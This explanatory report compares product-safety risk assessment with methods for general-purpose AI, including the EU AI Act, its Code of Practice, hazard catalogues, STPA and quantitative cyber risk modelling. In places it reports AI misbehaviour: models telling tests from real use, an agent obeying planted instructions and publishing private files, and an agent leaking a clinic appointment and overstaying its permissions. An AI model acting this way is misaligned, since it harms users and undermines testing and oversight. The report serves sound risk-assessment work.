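# Risk assessment for general-purpose AI systems with diffuse harms and changing hazards

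## How product risk assessment works and what general-purpose AI changes

Risk assessment is a systematic way to find out how a product can cause harm, how likely and how severe that harm would be, and whether people should accept the risk. Makers of machinery, toys and medical devices have done this for decades, mostly by following written standards, and regulators check their work before or after a product goes on sale. The method developed around products such as kettles, which have one main job and stay the same after they are sold.

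This method does not fit general-purpose AI well. The term covers AI models, and the systems companies build on them, that can do many different tasks and have no single intended use, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 700 million or more people use leading AI systems every week. They draft letters, ask about symptoms, write software and, in some cases, run scams, while developers keep updating the systems. Some of the resulting harm is dramatic and easy to trace, but much of it is too small to notice in any single case. Assessors therefore need to know which parts of the older method still work and which need replacing.

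### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability, risk

The common vocabulary comes from *Safety aspects* (2014), which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish for people who write safety standards. Engineers know it as Guide 51. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how far people are exposed to the hazard, whether a hazardous event happens, and whether anyone can then avoid or limit the harm. A bottle of bleach is the same hazard in a locked cupboard as on a nursery floor, but the risk is higher on the floor because children can reach it.

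Risk assessment for general-purpose AI needs broader definitions of harm and hazard. Harm has to include damage to rights and institutions, such as a biased hiring decision or a corrupted election. A hazard may be a capability (the model can write working malware), a tendency (it agrees with users who are wrong) or a form of access (it can send email from someone's account).

Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-Related Risk*, borrow a finer division of risk from disaster research. In their volcano example, the eruption is the hazard, the people and buildings in its path are the exposure, and vulnerability is how badly those people would fare, which depends on things like shelters and evacuation plans. Reducing any of the three can lower the risk. Governments removed a hazard when they banned asbestos, closing a weak bridge reduces exposure, and a spam filter makes its owner less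 vulnerable. Zanotti and colleagues point out that even a minimal hazard can carry a high risk when exposure is high, which matters a great deal for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

### The product-safety loop

ISO/IEC describe assessment as a loop that the assessor repeats until the risk is tolerable:

1. State who will use the product and for what, and work out the reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use that the supplier did not intend but that predictable human behaviour will produce.
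2. List the hazards at every stage, from installation to disposal.
3. Estimate the probability and severity of the harm from each.
4. Judge whether the risk is tolerable.
5. If it is not, reduce it, first by changing the design, then with guards and protective devices, and only then with warnings and instructions.
6. Check the residual risk, which is whatever remains, and go round again if it is still too high.

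Step 5 uses this order because experience shows that guards fail or people bypass them, and users ignore instructions, whereas a safer design tends to stay safe.

ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), known as ISO 14971, applies the loop to medical equipment and adds some checks. Manufacturers must check whether a safety measure has created a new risk, evaluate the residual risks both individually and together, and keep collecting information after the device leaves the factory. ISO does not set an acceptable level of risk. Manufacturers must write down their own objective criteria, and Guide 51 bases tolerable risk on society's current values "in a given context".

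A hospital infusion pump, which delivers painkillers, antibiotics or nutrients to a patient at a programmed rate, illustrates the risk assessment loop. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can state the pump's intended use in one sentence: staff in a health care facility use it "to pump fluids into a patient in a controlled manner". Foreseeable misuse is nearly as easy to describe. For example, a nurse might muffle a speaker that keeps sounding, or a patient at home might tamper with the settings. In its 2014 guidance on these pumps, the FDA names four hazards for the whole system: delivery errors such as the wrong dose, the wrong medicine, contamination, and physical injuries such as burns or electric shocks. It then groups examples of causes, such as kinked tubes, flat batteries and confusing screens, under eight headings.

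FDA's *White Paper* (2010) describes a cause that can illustrate the remaining steps, a software fault called "key bounce" in which a pump sometimes registered one press of the zero key as two. A nurse enters 10 and the pump reads 100. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group of hospitals owns 10,000 pumps and that staff program each one 2,000 times a year. The exposure is then 20 million entries a year. If the key bounces once in 100,000 entries, the hospitals get 200 wrong entries a year. If nurses catch nine in ten of them on the confirmation screen, 20 patients a year receive ten times the intended dose. An overdose that large can kill if the drug is a strong painkiller, so no hospital would call the risk tolerable.

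The maker first fixes the design. If new software cuts the bounce rate to one in ten million, there would be two wrong entries a year and one wrong dose every five years. The maker then adds a guard, perhaps a dose limit in the pump's drug library, and turns to training last. Next, the maker checks whether the guard has created a new hazard. FDA lists one such hazard, which is that staff who must bypass a limit very frequently stop paying attention to it. Finally, the maker assembles a safety case, a structured argument that links a claim about the pump's safety to the evidence for it.

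### Where the loop breaks

A hypothetical company offers a general assistant to 500 million people. The assistant answers questions, reads documents and images, writes code, searches the web and, with permission, acts in a user's email and calendar. Most people use it through the company's own app, but other firms also build it into their products. The company releases a new model every few months and adjusts instructions and filters between releases. If each user has ten conversations a week, the assistant handles 5 billion a week and reaches the pumps' yearly 20 million in about forty minutes. A fault that appears once in a million conversations would then appear 5,000 times a week.

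Step 1 is difficult for a general-purpose model because its intended use can't be stated as specifically as "pump fluids into a patient". Foreseeable misuse also helps little, because it means departing from an intended use, and here the intended use is more or less anything lawful. For example, a small employer who pastes in forty CVs and asks for the best five is neither following the instructions nor breaking them. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that the risk of general models is intractable to evaluate without defined operating conditions, because they have too many applications. She proposes assessing each application within stated limits, as aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design rather than "vehicles" in general.

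Listing hazards is also hard because of the kind of failure involved. Engineers distinguish random failures from systematic ones. Random failures come from wear or physical chance, as when a motor bearing gives out. Nobody can predict which motor will fail next, but testing a thousand of them gives a reliable average, and a spare helps because two seldom fail at once. Systematic failures come from a flaw in the design, so every copy fails when the conditions that trigger the flaw arise, including the spare. Key bounce is a systematic failure, as software faults generally are.

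Nearly all of the assistant's failures are systematic. A programmer can usually find the line of code behind an ordinary software fault and correct it, but nobody wrote a line that makes the assistant invent a court case. As Khlaaf puts it, the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns, not what it learns. The company can retrain the model and check whether it invents fewer cases, but it has no faulty part to replace. The assistant may answer the same question well once and badly the next time, seemingly at random, but the failure is still systematic because training has set the odds of a bad answer, and they are the same for every user of that version.

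This complicates the estimate in step 3, and Khlaaf calls the probability of such failures an open problem. A tester can put 10,000 legal questions to the assistant and count the invented cases, but the result holds only for those questions and that version. A motor's failure rate stays roughly the same from one hospital to another, while the assistant's rate changes with what people ask. Tests before release also have a weakness that pump tests don't. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, so the tests could miss a dangerous capability.

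Some of the worst hazards arise without any failure. For example, a fraudster can ask an assistant for a warm, well-spelled letter to a widow, and the assistant will write it. Khlaaf reminds AI developers that safety engineers have always asked what harm a system can do while meeting its specification, and that a system isn't safe just because it does what its makers wanted.

The widow never used the assistant, and neither the company nor its customer can see her loss. When a pump causes harm, it is mostly to the patient attached to it, in a building where staff keep records and have an incentive to find out what went wrong. ISO/IEC tell assessors to consider "others affected by the product", but for the assistant those others include job applicants, voters, teachers who mark homework and anyone with a bank account. Step 4 is also harder, because the context in which society would accept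 or reject the risk differs for each of these groups.

The FDA expects most changes to a pump to be significant enough to require a new submission from the maker. A company that alters its AI assistant several times a month could never finish a full assessment before the next change. Some changes also come from outside the company, such as users sharing a trick for getting past the filters.

### Four ways for harm to be diffuse

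Calling AI's harms "diffuse" can mean several things, and an assessor who confuses these meanings will look for evidence in the wrong place.

A single hazard can cause harm across different uses. For example, an assistant that agrees too readily with what users already believe can lead to a bad tax return, a missed diagnosis and a foolish lease. Specialists in tax, medicine and housing might each see a few odd cases, but only someone who looks at the cases together would see that they share a cause.

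Harm can also be spread across many people. If each of the 500 million users loses five minutes a year to checking invented references, the total is about 42 million hours. People don't file complaints over five minutes, so complaints won't reveal this harm, but a survey or a sample of conversations might.

Harm that spreads across providers is hard to assess for a different reason, which is that no single company has all the evidence. A criminal might draft a message with one firm's model, translate it with a second firm's and build a fake bank page with a third's, while each firm sees a fairly ordinary request. A slant shared by several popular assistants poses a similar problem, because each provider could truthfully say that its own contribution was small.

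Finally, a harm may be spread over time, building up so slowly that nobody can say when it began. Junior staff who hand their drafting to the assistant may be weaker editors six years later than their predecessors were, and by then they will have used a dozen versions of it. Only a study that follows people for years and includes a comparison group could show whether the assistant was responsible.

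A harm can be diffuse in all these ways at once, or diffuse in some and concentrated in others. The widow's loss, for example, involves several providers, but it falls on one person and she knows when it happened.

| | Infusion pump | General assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | One stated use, plus predictable misuse | Capabilities, tendencies and access, with open-ended uses |
| Source of harm | Wear, design flaws, user error | Training and design, user error, or correct performance of a harmful request |
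| Estimate | Rates from tests and service records | Rates that shift with the version and with what people ask |
| Who bears the harm | Mostly the patient | Users, strangers, institutions |
| Judging acceptability | Clinical benefit against risk, largely for the same person | Benefits and risks that often fall on different people |
| After release | Changes are occasional, and most need a new submission | Changes are routine, and some come from outside the company |

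### How much of this is new?

A safety specialist could fairly object that the table makes the pump look easier to assess than it is, and AI more unusual than it is. Doctors prescribe approved medicines for conditions the manufacturer never tested, and some side effects emerge only after many patients have used a drug for years. The maker of an industrial solvent cannot name every workshop that buys it. Hospitals and fraud rings use the same operating system, and its maker changes it every month. The standards allow for much of this. ISO/IEC say that a safety standard can address long-term health consequences, and that its drafters should consider unintended uses that experience makes predictable. ISO counts product changes as part of a device's life after production.

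Even infusion pumps, which have a single purpose, had systematic failures that came to light after sale. From 2005 through 2009, FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving the pumps, including injuries and deaths, and firms carried out 87 recalls. A report does not prove that the pump caused the event, but FDA concluded that many of the problems came from deficient design and engineering, across manufacturers and types of pump. It also admitted that its case-by-case response had not been adequate.

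The objection is largely right about each feature on its own, since open-ended use, late harm and frequent updates all have precedents that AI assessors can learn from. But the older products each had something fixed that assessors could rely on. A medicine is the same molecule for every patient, so a side effect in one trial is evidence about the next batch. A spreadsheet carries out functions that its programmers specified. The assistant combines open-ended uses, a changing design and behaviour that nobody specified, which is hard to find in the earlier cases.

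### Two approaches in EU law

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, keeps the product-safety loop and adds a second approach. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, the Act regulates AI systems based on the risks they pose and general-purpose models based on their capabilities.

Under the EU's *AI Act*, a system's use determines whether it is high-risk. The European Commission's overview of the Act lists high-risk uses such as scoring exams, sorting CVs, assessing credit and helping with robot-assisted surgery. *Article 9*, in the Commission's current text, requires the provider of a high-risk system to follow a process that closely resembles the ISO loop. The provider identifies the risks of using the system for its intended purpose, estimates the risks under both that use and foreseeable misuse, reduces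 them first by design, then by controls, then by information, and judges whether the residual risk is acceptable. "Intended purpose" means the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, technical documentation and sales material.

These duties do not apply yet. Those for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools, were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed all the duties. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that have their own safety rules. They were postponed partly because standards were late. According to the European Parliament, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 only one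 of the required standards, on quality management, had appeared.

For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act replaces intended purpose with "systemic risk". These rules have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's text of *Article 3* defines the term in one long sentence, which is easier to follow in parts.

- The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced models can do. The bar therefore rises as the field advances, and a harm that much weaker models cause just as readily seems to fall outside.
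- It must have "a significant impact on the Union market", meaning the EU's single market, and the definition gives two alternative grounds for that impact. One is the models' reach, which for the assistant would be its 500 million users and the firms that build on it.
- The other ground is harm, "actual or reasonably foreseeable", to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, to public security, or to society at large. Nobody has to wait for the damage to occur. The list also goes well beyond the health, property and environment of Guide 51.
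- Lastly, the risk must be one "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain". The value chain runs from the company that trains the model, through firms that build products on it, to the people who use them. A flaw in the model can reappear in every one of those products.

This definition doesn't mention intended purpose. According to *Recital 110*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, systemic risk grows with a model's capabilities and reach, can arise at any point in the model's life, and depends on factors such as autonomy, access to tools and how easily someone can remove the safeguards. Its examples include help with biological weapons, discriminatory content and chain reactions that affect an entire city. A voluntary code of practice gives providers more detailed lists of what to look for.

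One product can fall under both approaches. If a firm builds the assistant's model into a recruitment tool, the tool needs a high-risk assessment for that purpose, and the company behind the model still has to deal with systemic risk. It is less clear what happens when an employer pastes the forty CVs into the general app. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* sets out the dispute. Providers can argue that failing to prevent a use is not the same as intending it, which would move most of the responsibility to the employer. Regulators might answer that a provider whose usage policy includes a high-risk application has accepted it as a function of the system.

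Both legal definitions probably exclude the 42 million hours lost to invented references, so an assessor who used only those definitions could leave this harm out. Everyday office writing is not on the high-risk list, and much weaker models also invent references, so the harm is hardly specific to the most advanced capabilities.

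## Setting the scope and identifying hazards

An assessor first has to decide what to assess. This is quick for the infusion pump, because the maker sells one object. For the assistant, the assessor has at least three options. They could assess the model on its own, the whole system (which adds the company's instructions, its filters, and tools such as web search and email), or one deployment, such as a housing charity's use of the assistant in its advice line.

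The choice of what to assess determines which hazards the assessor can find. A model on its own can't send an email, so someone who tests only the model won't discover that an assistant built on it sends private details to the wrong people. Someone who assesses a charity's advice line that uses the model may well find bad advice about eviction notices, but has little reason to check whether the model can write malware.

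### Starting from the use or from the model

Khlaaf addresses the intractable risk of general models by starting from how a model is used. To set the limits of an assessment, she borrows a concept from automated driving, the operational design domain, which describes the conditions in which a system is designed to work properly. A self-driving car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may be dangerous in a city or in snow, so its makers state the roads and weather it can handle and assess it within those limits.

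For AI she replaces roads and weather with five categories:

- the application, such as health, law or journalism
- the people involved, including users, the people the data describes and anyone who reviews the output
- the "vector", or the part of the system where the hazard arises, such as the training data or the interface
- protected characteristics, such as race or disability
- assets, such as data, money and equipment

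The assessor chooses an application and then works through the other categories, asking what could go wrong in each combination. In one of Khlaaf's examples, the application is health, the vector is training data and the protected characteristic is race. From this combination, the assessor can identify the risk that a skin-cancer classifier trained on too few images of darker skin will miss cancers in some patients. A test of the classifier's average accuracy could easily hide this problem.

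This approach requires a separate assessment for every application. Khlaaf's sample lists contain 17 application areas and 19 protected characteristics, which make 323 pairs, and an area like "law" includes many applications. The charity could do this for its advice line. The company behind the assistant could do it for the uses it advertises, but not for all the uses that 500 million people come up with.

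An operating limit also has to be enforced. A car can hand control back to the driver when it starts to snow, but the assistant can't detect whether forty CVs come from an employer or from a student doing an exercise. A company that sets its own limits may also set them where the evidence looks best. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) warn in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that assessors who want a manageable argument for safety can end up defining a context narrower than the one in which people will use the system.

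Providers who sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (the Code) start by examining what a model can do, how it tends to behave and what it has access to, before they know all its uses. The Code's Safety and Security chapter, which dates from July 2025, formally covers models, not systems, but providers should still consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the software that others may build the model into and the computing power it will have when it runs.

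The Code also uses "model" broadly, to include the most advanced versions, those with few or no safeguards, and those that many people use. This is sensible, because if the assistant's maker tested only the filtered version, it wouldn't know what users could get by bypassing the filters.

Starting hazard identification from the model avoids a lot of repetition. A tendency to invent facts will cause trouble in law, medicine and housing, and the company can study it once. But the company can't use this approach to learn how much damage an invented fact does in a particular office.

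### What happened when police forces stopped building their own tools

Policing is a good test of both approaches because police forces used purpose-built AI for years before general-purpose tools arrived. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) compares the two. To build a tool that estimates whether someone will reoffend, developers had to define the task, collect past cases with known outcomes and measure the errors. They or their critics could then compare the error rates for different ethnic groups. Some of these tools were still unfair, as Relins and Birks acknowledge, but building them required developers to do much of an assessor's work.

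A police officer can turn a general-purpose model into a working tool by writing a prompt. The force can then use it without defining the task or deciding what a good answer looks like. Relins and Birks conclude that safety work, once part of building the tool, has become an optional extra. They argue from earlier research and from how the technology works, and don't measure errors in any police force. Their paper is therefore convincing on why the work disappears, but less informative about how much harm follows.

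An operational design domain would restore much of that work, because the force would have to write down the task, the readers and the people affected. But the paper's examples show how hard this would be. Using AI to summarise an incident report looks like routine paperwork, but a supervisor may then rely on the summary to decide whether to escalate a concern about a vulnerable person. An assessment of "drafting summaries" would miss this unless someone traced who later used the summaries.

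Assessing one application at a time can also miss cumulative effects. If every police officer uses AI to draft reports and summarise evidence, each use may deserve a low risk score, but together they change what the force knows and remembers. Relins and Birks think this effect could matter more than any single high-stakes use.

Relins and Birks also give the Code's approach some support. They take the model as their unit of analysis because its tendencies carry over into every product built on it, including products that only look purpose-built. A provider following the Code should notice if a model tends to invent facts or to describe some groups more harshly than others. But the provider would still not know what effect an invented detail has in a child-protection file, and Relins and Birks argue that findings from one setting transfer poorly to another. They recommend using narrow tools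 where feasible and pausing operational police use of general-purpose AI until there is evidence from policing itself.

A pause might not stop officers who already use these tools on their own initiative. But even a reader who rejects a pause can accept that studying only the model or only the task is not enough. The provider has to study the model, and the organisation that uses it has to study the task, whichever of them is legally responsible for the result.

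A reasonable scope for the assistant is the current model with all its tools, with and without its filters, in the company's own app and in the main products other firms have built on it. The assessor should record the version, the languages and the groups of non-users whom the assistant can affect. The assessor should also list what the assessment leaves out, such as versions other firms have retrained, so that readers don't assume those products were found safe.

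### The Code's process for identifying risks

Even after setting the scope, the assessor has no complete list of uses to search for hazards. Four methods instead start from types of harm, lists that other people have made, properties of the system, and the way people and software control it.

Providers who follow the Code start by compiling possible risks of five types, under Commitment 2 and Appendix 1: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Examples include major accidents, concentration of power, and risks to public mental health, privacy and the environment. Providers also draw on past incidents, near misses and what they know about similar models.

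They then look at the nature and sources of each candidate. Six "contributing characteristics" describe the kind of risk that should worry them. The risk:

- grows with the model's capabilities
- grows with its reach
- can materialise quickly
- can set off other risks
- is hard to reverse
- lets a few people cause disproportionate damage

The list of sources is longer, with 14 capabilities, 10 tendencies and 13 forms of access or other circumstances. It includes the ability to use tools, discriminatory bias, the number of users and interactions with other AI systems.

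Providers keep the candidates that fit the legal definition of systemic risk. Whatever that search turns up, they must always assess four risks:

- **Weapons:** help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** help with large, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

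Finally, they write scenarios that describe how each risk could come about.

The fixed list prevents signatories from skipping the potentially catastrophic risks. The open-ended search depends much more on the provider. It excludes any risk that isn't specific to the most advanced capabilities, however much harm that risk does. The contributing characteristics include speed but not slow accumulation, although a slow harm can still qualify if it is far-reaching or hard to reverse. Providers also decide how many scenarios are "appropriate" and how detailed to make them, so two companies could both follow the process and produce very different lists.

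### Risk catalogues

An assessor can also use lists of hazards that others have already identified. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected AI risks from published classifications into a searchable database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). By March 2026 it held 1,725 risks from 74 sources, according to Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*. The database sorts risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. It also sorts them by whether a person or an AI system causes the risk, whether this is intentional, and whether it happens before or after release.

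Assessors can use this to find hazards they might otherwise overlook. For example, someone assessing the assistant could ask for unintentional harms that arise after release from the way people interact with AI. The results would include overreliance and loss of autonomy, which a team of security engineers might not have thought of.

The catalogue also shows how incomplete a single list tends to be. When the catalogue contained 65 documents, Slattery and colleagues found that the average document mentioned 8 of the 24 subdomains and the most thorough mentioned 19. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm appeared in 57% of the documents, pollution of the information ecosystem in 16%, and risks from several AI systems interacting in 5%.

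These percentages measure how often people write about a risk, not how likely or severe it is. Merging dozens of lists also can't reveal a hazard that is missing from all of them. Khlaaf made a related complaint about an earlier list of harms from language models, saying that such lists don't show how the harms apply to a particular system or how probable they are. The repository's entry on false or misleading information would remind the assessor to consider invented references, but it wouldn't show how much time the assistant's users lose checking them.

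### Aspect-oriented hazard analysis

Wisakanto and colleagues argue that assessors keep returning to commonly discussed risks and need a more systematic way to find others. They divide an AI system and its surroundings into four kinds of "aspects". Capabilities are what the system can do, domain knowledge covers fields such as biology or psychology, and affordances are the inputs, settings and surroundings that let it act. Impact domains are where harm occurs, from people's bodies to public institutions and ecosystems. Each kind branches into groups, then aspects, then clusters of hazards, then individual hazards. The hazards listed are only examples, and assessors have to add those that fit their own system.

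Assessors then go through the aspects in three ways.

In bottleneck analysis, the assessor takes one aspect of the system at a time, imagines it at its highest plausible level, keeps everything else as it is, and asks what harm becomes possible. For example, if the assistant could send any number of emails without asking its user, but could reason no better than it does now, one misread message could lead to a hundred wrong replies before the user noticed.

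Competence-incompetence analysis separates harm a system causes by doing something well from harm it causes by doing something badly. For example, a system that writes a fraudster's letter to a widow causes harm through competence, while one that invents a court case causes harm through incompetence. Some of the worst cases could combine the two, as when a system plans skilfully but misunderstands a safety rule. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that standard measures such as accuracy mostly detect incompetence.

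Interaction analysis involves examining aspects in pairs. For example, medical knowledge and access to a calendar are fairly harmless separately, but together they let the assistant infer an illness from a series of appointments. Fifty aspects form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. For groups of three or more, Wisakanto and colleagues therefore suggest working from known and imagined threats instead of trying every combination.

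The main attraction of this method is that the assessor can begin at either end. Someone who starts from an impact domain, such as a society's shared ways of finding out what is true, can work back to the system and may find slow harms that no test of the model would suggest. The drawback is that the analysis is deliberately shallow. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one, and they later sort the resulting scenarios into broad bands of probability and severity. Assessors also still have to think of the hazards themselves, although the method shows them where to look.

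### System-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) comes from engineering, where people use it on aircraft, cars and railways. It builds on an accident model by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) explains her insight that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems start with unsafe interactions and poor control among parts that each work as designed. Analysts therefore study who controls what, as well as which parts might break.

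Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, sets out four stages:

1. List the losses that people want to avoid, and the states of the system that could lead to them in the worst circumstances. STPA analysts call these states hazards.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what gives commands, what receives them and what feedback comes back. A controller can be a person, a team, a program or an AI agent.
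3. Take each command and ask when it would be unsafe. There are four possibilities: nobody gives the command when it is needed, someone gives it and it causes a hazard, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts for the wrong length of time.
4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about, and what would prevent it.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts these steps to a simple AI agent that resolves calendar clashes. The agent can list events, change them and send emails. In the paper's example, a user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting and the user agrees. It then emails the user's colleagues and mentions the appointment. The calendar and email tools both worked, and the user had approved moving the meeting.

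To anticipate this, Doshi and colleagues begin with what each person values. The user values privacy, so one loss is the leak of private information. The other people at the meeting value timely notice, so another loss is hearing about a change too late. They derive from these losses the requirements that emails contain only essential details unless the user authorises more, and that the agent promptly tell everyone about a change. The requirements conflict slightly, because the agent has to notify people and so can't protect privacy by sending no email.

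Doshi and colleagues chose a narrow agent on purpose. They say general-purpose agents are hard to secure because their wide scope makes it hard to state precise safety requirements. Khlaaf's problem therefore applies to STPA too, since an analyst who can't say what the assistant is for will struggle with the first stage. In practice, the analyst has to pick one function at a time to analyze.

STPA can also identify hazards well beyond the software. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied it and two related methods to a hypothetical AI company whose staff use coding agents. They based the company on public documents, so their findings illustrate the methods and don't describe any real firm. For example, they found that the published arrangements gave someone authority to widen a model's deployment but named nobody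 with authority to narrow it, a gap that testing the model would not reveal. They also found that monitoring could work as planned and still come too late to prevent harm.

Carlucci and colleagues also used the functional resonance analysis method, which deals with ordinary variation in how people do their jobs. They used it to show how safeguards could gradually become less independent and less well matched to the risk without any single failure of control. An analyst who used only STPA and checked one command at a time could miss this decline.

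Two teams using STPA are also likely to produce different lists. Carlucci and colleagues say this is normal for methods that depend on judgement, and that the benefit is a written record others can check. The work also takes time. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months to analyse the reliability of a service. An earlier analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Five months is a long time for a company that releases a new model every few months, though Mylius expects such a company to reuse much of the analysis from one product to the next.

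Language models could do some of the analysis, since the method breaks it into small, well-defined tasks. But using an AI system as the analyst introduces its own hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to such a tool and identifies several, including a tampered system description that steers the analysis and a report released with unresolved errors.

### Two hazard lists for the assistant

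The Code's process and STPA start furthest apart, so they make a useful comparison.

Suppose the assistant's maker begins with the Code and lists the four compulsory risks. It then goes through the sources of risk and notes that the assistant has 500 million users, can persuade people, uses tools, sometimes invents facts, and tends to agree with its users. When the maker compares these facts with the five types of risk, it sees that the assistant could harm the mental health of people who rely on it heavily, leak information from users' mailboxes, rank job applicants unfairly, and gradually erode office workers' skills.

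The company must then ask which of these are specific to the most advanced capabilities. Mailbox leaks probably are, because weaker models couldn't be trusted to run a mailbox by themselves. Unfair ranking of CVs probably isn't, since much weaker models can also rank CVs unfairly. The other two are harder to classify. For the loss of skill, the answer might depend on whether workers would hand over as much of their drafting to a worse model.

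Now suppose an STPA analyst takes only the email and calendar function. The losses are that private information reaches the wrong person, that the user misses something important, and that somebody acts on a message the user never meant to send. The company controls the assistant through instructions and permissions, the user controls it through requests and approvals, and the assistant controls the mail and calendar programs. The user gets feedback as short notices on a screen. For the command "send an email", the four questions give the following:

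- **Missing:** the assistant moves a meeting and tells nobody.
- **Harmful:** it tells colleagues about the clinic appointment.
- **Badly timed:** it accepts an invitation before the user has seen the price.
- **Too long:** the user lets it answer messages for one afternoon, and it is still answering them a month later.

The analyst also examines the user's own command, which is to approve a message. If the assistant asks for approval forty times a day, the user will probably stop reading the requests. Doshi and colleagues note that excessive notifications have this effect, and the FDA had the same concern about hospital staff who must repeatedly bypass a pump's dose limits.

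| Hazard or harm | Code's process | STPA of email and calendar |
|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons or major cyberattacks | Always assessed | Not found |
| Manipulation of large populations | Always assessed | Not found |
| Private details in an email | Found as a general privacy risk | Found, with a sequence of events |
| A meeting moved without notice | Not found | Found |
| A permission that outlasts its purpose | Not found | Found |
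| Approval without reading | Human oversight is a listed source | Found, with a likely cause |
| Unfair ranking of job applicants | Found, then probably dropped | Not found |
| Gradual loss of skill at work | Found, might be dropped | Not found |
| Hours lost to invented references | Probably dropped | Not found |
| A scam that uses three companies' models | Partly covered | Not found |

Only two of the ten rows are clearly on both lists, and even there the results differ. The Code's process gives the company a topic to investigate, while STPA gives it a specific problem that an engineer could fix soon. Some of the difference comes from scope, as an STPA of the assistant's writing functions might have found the invented references. But the analyst would have needed a reason to choose those functions, and the Code's broad list of harms could supply one. It therefore makes sense to use the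 Code's process to choose which functions to analyze, and then use STPA to analyze them in detail.

Neither list works well for the last four rows. An aspect-oriented search might work better for the loss of skill, because the assessor could start with people's working lives and ask what the assistant would have to do to damage them.

### Hazards that assessors commonly miss

Many assessments cover only well-known hazards. Mylius found in 2025 that some leading AI companies' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, expert discussions and forecasting, but described no systematic way of identifying hazards. Workshop participants will tend to name hazards they have read about. Wisakanto and colleagues criticise the companies' frameworks for concentrating on misuse and a few technical capabilities. Companies have good reason to spend more effort on the worst hazards, because a pandemic would be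 far worse than any number of minor harms such as missed meetings, and safety staff have limited time. But this doesn't justify leaving the other hazards off the list, because then nobody can compare them. The Code's four compulsory risks could make the problem worse if providers assess nothing else.

Assessors also leave out interactions between systems, partly because each team tests its own product. Doshi and colleagues describe a case on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in which an AI agent followed planted instructions, opened private files and published their contents. Reading files and publishing text are both ordinary tasks for a coding agent, and the harm came from doing one after the other. Interactions across companies are even harder to find because no single assessor can draw the whole control structure. For the scam on the widow, the company could at least write a scenario in which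 its model does only one step, and ask what would be visible during that step.

Slow harms often disappear from a risk assessment because no test exists for them. A company can measure in an afternoon how often its model invents a court case, but it has no quick check for a gradual loss of skill. If the assessment form has a column for test results, the cell for the slow harm will be empty, and somebody may delete the row during a busy release week. Wisakanto and colleagues trace part of the problem to an old assumption that harms are uncommon and obvious, and that engineers can patch them once they appear.

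The assessor can guard against this by keeping the row and writing "no test yet" in the cell. The entry should name the evidence that would settle the question, who has to get it and the date when the company will look again.

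## Estimating risk from traceable events

After listing the hazards, the assessor has to estimate how likely each harm is and how bad it would be. This is easiest when the harm is an identifiable event, such as a theft or a power cut, because people can count such events, add up the damage and trace the steps that led to them. The infusion pump's key bounce caused harm of this kind, and three numbers were enough to estimate it.

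The best-studied case for general-purpose AI is the use of models to help with cyberattacks. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a paper about using AI to estimate risks, describes it as one of the most developed areas of AI risk modelling. Assessors can start from the history of cyberattacks before AI, and they can measure much of the damage in money.

AI companies' safety frameworks mostly deal with capabilities. A company tests what its model can do and adds safeguards when the model reaches a set level. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) points out that a capability is only the source of a risk. Someone who knows that a model can write malware still doesn't know how many people will use it for that, whom they will attack or what the victims will lose.

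Murray and colleagues want to estimate the damage itself, so that an assessor could say, for example, that there is a 10% chance of more than $1 billion in damage next year. Aviation regulators already use figures like this. In the US, failures that would stop a plane from flying on and landing safely must happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

### Six steps from a scenario to a number

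Murray and colleagues treat risk as the harm that comes from a sequence of events. They multiply how often the sequence starts, how likely it is to run to the end, and how much harm follows. The work has six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios. Each combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. The lists that Murray and colleagues start from give 560 combinations, so they keep those that are common, plausible and likely to change with AI.
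2. Break each scenario into factors. For an attack, these are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success.
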